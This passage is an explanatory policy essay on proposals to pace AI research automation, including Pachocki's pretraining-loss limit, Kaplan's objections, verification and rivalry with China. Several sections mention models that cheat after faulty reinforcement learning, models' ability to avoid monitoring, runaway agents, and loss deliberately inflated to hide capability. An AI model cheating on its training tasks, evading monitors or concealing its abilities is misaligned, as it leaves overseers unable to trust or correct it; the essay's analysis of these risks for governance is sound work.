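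His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators continuous access like that of employees, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to delay better models could look very similar.

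Amodei compares the evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), the critic David Karpf objects that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can punish the bank. In the example above, evaluators without that backing would be enough for companies that expect to lose 400 in a disaster, but not for those that expect to lose 100.

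Anthropic had already suggested some penalties in its June proposals for legislation, which listed automated AI research among four risks that the law should cover (Anthropic, 2026). One option was to let a government agency fine a company or stop it from deploying further models if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The proposals did not limit how fast a company could develop models. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law also include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

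The Institute for Progress, an American policy research organisation, is more cautious. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) object that the July statement gives no specific justification for its claims and that "pacing" could mean many different policies. They propose first identifying which kinds of automated research are likely to be dangerous and setting a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to either serving customers or making research automation safer.

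This would make slowing down less expensive, since a company could earn money from the chips it took away from research. Fist and colleagues think AI could still improve much faster than it does today. But someone has to set the thresholds, and Anthropic's experience with its own thresholds shows how much can depend on their wording.

### A common limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki proposed a more measurable limit in November. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers then test it on text it has not seen. For each token, they take the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average of

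−log(probability)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40 percent would have a loss of 0.92, and one that always gave it 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69. A lower loss is better. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, and accepted that this would show competitors where the company stood. He proposed that developers agree not to cross a limit, based on loss and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects current methods of auditing models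 to become less reliable.

OpenAI may reach that range soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.876, roughly the loss of GPT-4.5, to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate but less than 14 months at the new one. Part of the acceleration could be measurement error, because OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code.

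Loss has an advantage over the number of training operations, which American and European laws use. A more efficient algorithm could train an equally good model with few enough operations to stay under a limit on operations, but a limit based on loss would still cover that model.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss was useful for research, but saw three problems with using it as a limit.

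First, loss does not reflect anything a model learns in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's index of capability. The table gives approximate figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
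| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher.

This is a serious gap in any limit on coding agents, because they get much of their skill from reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic tests. A company could stop improving its pretraining and still sell a better coding agent every few months. It could also use each new agent in its own research.

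The second problem is that companies could raise a model's loss to make it look less capable than it is. Suppose a company trains a model to give one token in a hundred a tenth of the probability it otherwise would. The loss rises by 0.01 × log 10, or 0.023. That would hide about a year of progress at OpenAI's old rate, or nearly two months at the recent one, and the model would be just as useful for most work. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. They think auditors could catch obvious tricks by reading the training code and briefly retraining the model to reveal hidden abilities, but that some changes to training would be hard to classify.

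Third, a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). A loss limit could therefore slow progress but make the resulting models more likely to cheat.

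### How much would a loss limit slow progress?

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as it did among the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If leading companies' models behave the same way, a limit on pretraining loss would slow progress by about half at most. The effect might well be smaller, because companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning than the developers in Ivanov's data did.

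Until recently, a limit would have done even less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from training after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A limit would therefore restrict OpenAI much more now than in 2025, and Kaplan's examples are all from the earlier period.

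Companies would also have to agree on how to measure loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one model divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues also think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test set.

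Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens when the limit ends. Companies would keep discovering better training methods while it was in force, and could use them all at once if someone relaxed or broke the limit. Rivals could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because it would gain some time and companies could improve it later. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well.

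Kaplan suggests combining loss with measures of a finished model's capability, its ability to avoid monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would cover the gains from reinforcement learning. But a company could still dispute whether it had reached a limit, because even METR's investigation inside Anthropic left wide uncertainty about the pace of progress.

The exchange is a small example of rivals cooperating. OpenAI disclosed information that could help its competitors, and Anthropic did the same 12 days later. Neither agreed to slow down, but companies that already share such figures would find it easier to negotiate a limit.

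### Delayed benefits and protected leaders

Slowing AI would also delay its possible benefits for medicine and the economy. Amodei takes this seriously, partly because his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. Fist and colleagues argue that society could gain a lot from wider use of existing models while research slowed. Wider use would not replace discoveries that require a better model.

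A second objection is that the leading companies would be writing rules for their own market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan, but argues that the head of the company winning the race shouldn't decide how fast the race goes. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

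Whether a limit protects the leader depends on its form. Suppose one company scores 170 on a capability index and its rival scores 160. If neither may go above 175, the rival can catch up. If each may gain at most 10 points a year, the leader can stay ahead for as long as the limit lasts. Pachocki's proposal is the first kind of limit, so it would probably hold back the leader more than its followers. It would also hold back companies that joined but not those that refused, which could keep improving their models and might be less careful.

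Checking compliance is likely to be the hardest part of slowing down together. Fist and colleagues recommend creating a government and industry consortium to develop ways of verifying what AI chips are doing, and building a data centre where outsiders could verify all the work. This technology still has to be built and tested, so an agreement made now would have to rely mainly on inspectors and company disclosures.

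### Rivalry with China

Amodei says democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while seeking cooperation with China on safety. The size of American companies' lead limits how long they could slow down without being overtaken.

The gap in computing power between the United States and China appears to be large. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. This estimate compares two sites, not the countries' total capacity. A gap in computing power also does not translate directly into a lead in capability, because better algorithms have been the main source of recent progress and Chinese researchers can find those too.

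Chinese researchers are working on self-improving AI in public. In September, 35 researchers, some from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, published a plan for AI that could build its own successors, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). They described five levels, from AI that carries out improvements designed by people to AI that redesigns the improvement process itself. They placed three-quarters of 491 existing papers in the first two levels and 5.9 percent in the highest. They saw coding as the clearest route because tests give immediate feedback, but they considered lasting improvement across generations of models an unsolved problem.

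The plan shows that Chinese researchers share the goal, but not that they are close to reaching it. Even at the plan's highest level, people can still set the objectives and veto releases. The Rundown AI reports that a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry rejected AI warnings aimed at China while calling for international cooperation on governing AI.

Companies with a lead can slow down for a while before their rivals catch up. Suppose American companies are a year ahead, and Chinese companies advance at the pace the American companies kept before slowing down. If the American companies stop completely, they lose their lead in one year. If they continue at half speed, the lead lasts two years, and they have twice as long to prepare for each new level of capability as they would at full speed. This is a reason to prefer slowing down to stopping, but the calculation fails if Chinese companies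 can steal or copy the American models.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also asks why the United States should expect to control an AI that powerful. If it couldn't, China would have the same problem, which gives both governments some reason to agree on limits.

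### The US government's position

In early December 2026 the US government was relying on voluntary commitments, mainly the White House accord on internal safety teams and outside auditors. President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two countries respond to an attack by runaway agents, but it would not limit what either builds.

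Altman has suggested that discussions about loss could help companies meet their promise under the accord to develop safety standards. A binding limit would need more than discussions. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), but Trump could veto a law he considered too strict.

### Limiting research without limiting coding products

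Research and coding products use the same models, so a limit on the models themselves would affect both. A limit on how companies use the models could target research more selectively. A company knows which of its chips run agents for customers and which run agents and experiments for its own research, so an inspector could check how much computing power goes to research. The threshold plan from Fist and colleagues would work roughly this way.

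The boundary between restricted AI research and ordinary coding is harder to enforce among customers. An agent that repairs a data pipeline does much the same work for a bank as for an AI startup, and a company could move restricted research to a partner that buys its coding agent. But experiments on leading models need many chips, so a rule could be limited to agents that start or manage very large training runs, which would leave most software developers unaffected.

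Another possibility is to limit how quickly one model may help build the next. Parekh reports that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of Amodei's speed limit. Suppose a rule made a company wait 14 days before a new model could work on its successor. The wait would lengthen a six-month development cycle by about 8 percent, but it would double a cycle that automation had cut to 14 days. The rule would therefore slow companies only slightly at today's pace and much more if research approached full recursive self-improvement.

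Even a limit designed to spare the coding market would still affect it somewhat. Customers could keep using the agents they already had, but making a better coding agent is itself AI research, and the companies increasingly use agents to do it. If the limit slowed that research, customers would wait longer for the next version. A company outside the agreement could offer them a better agent in the meantime, so the pressure to break the limit would come partly from competition for coding customers.
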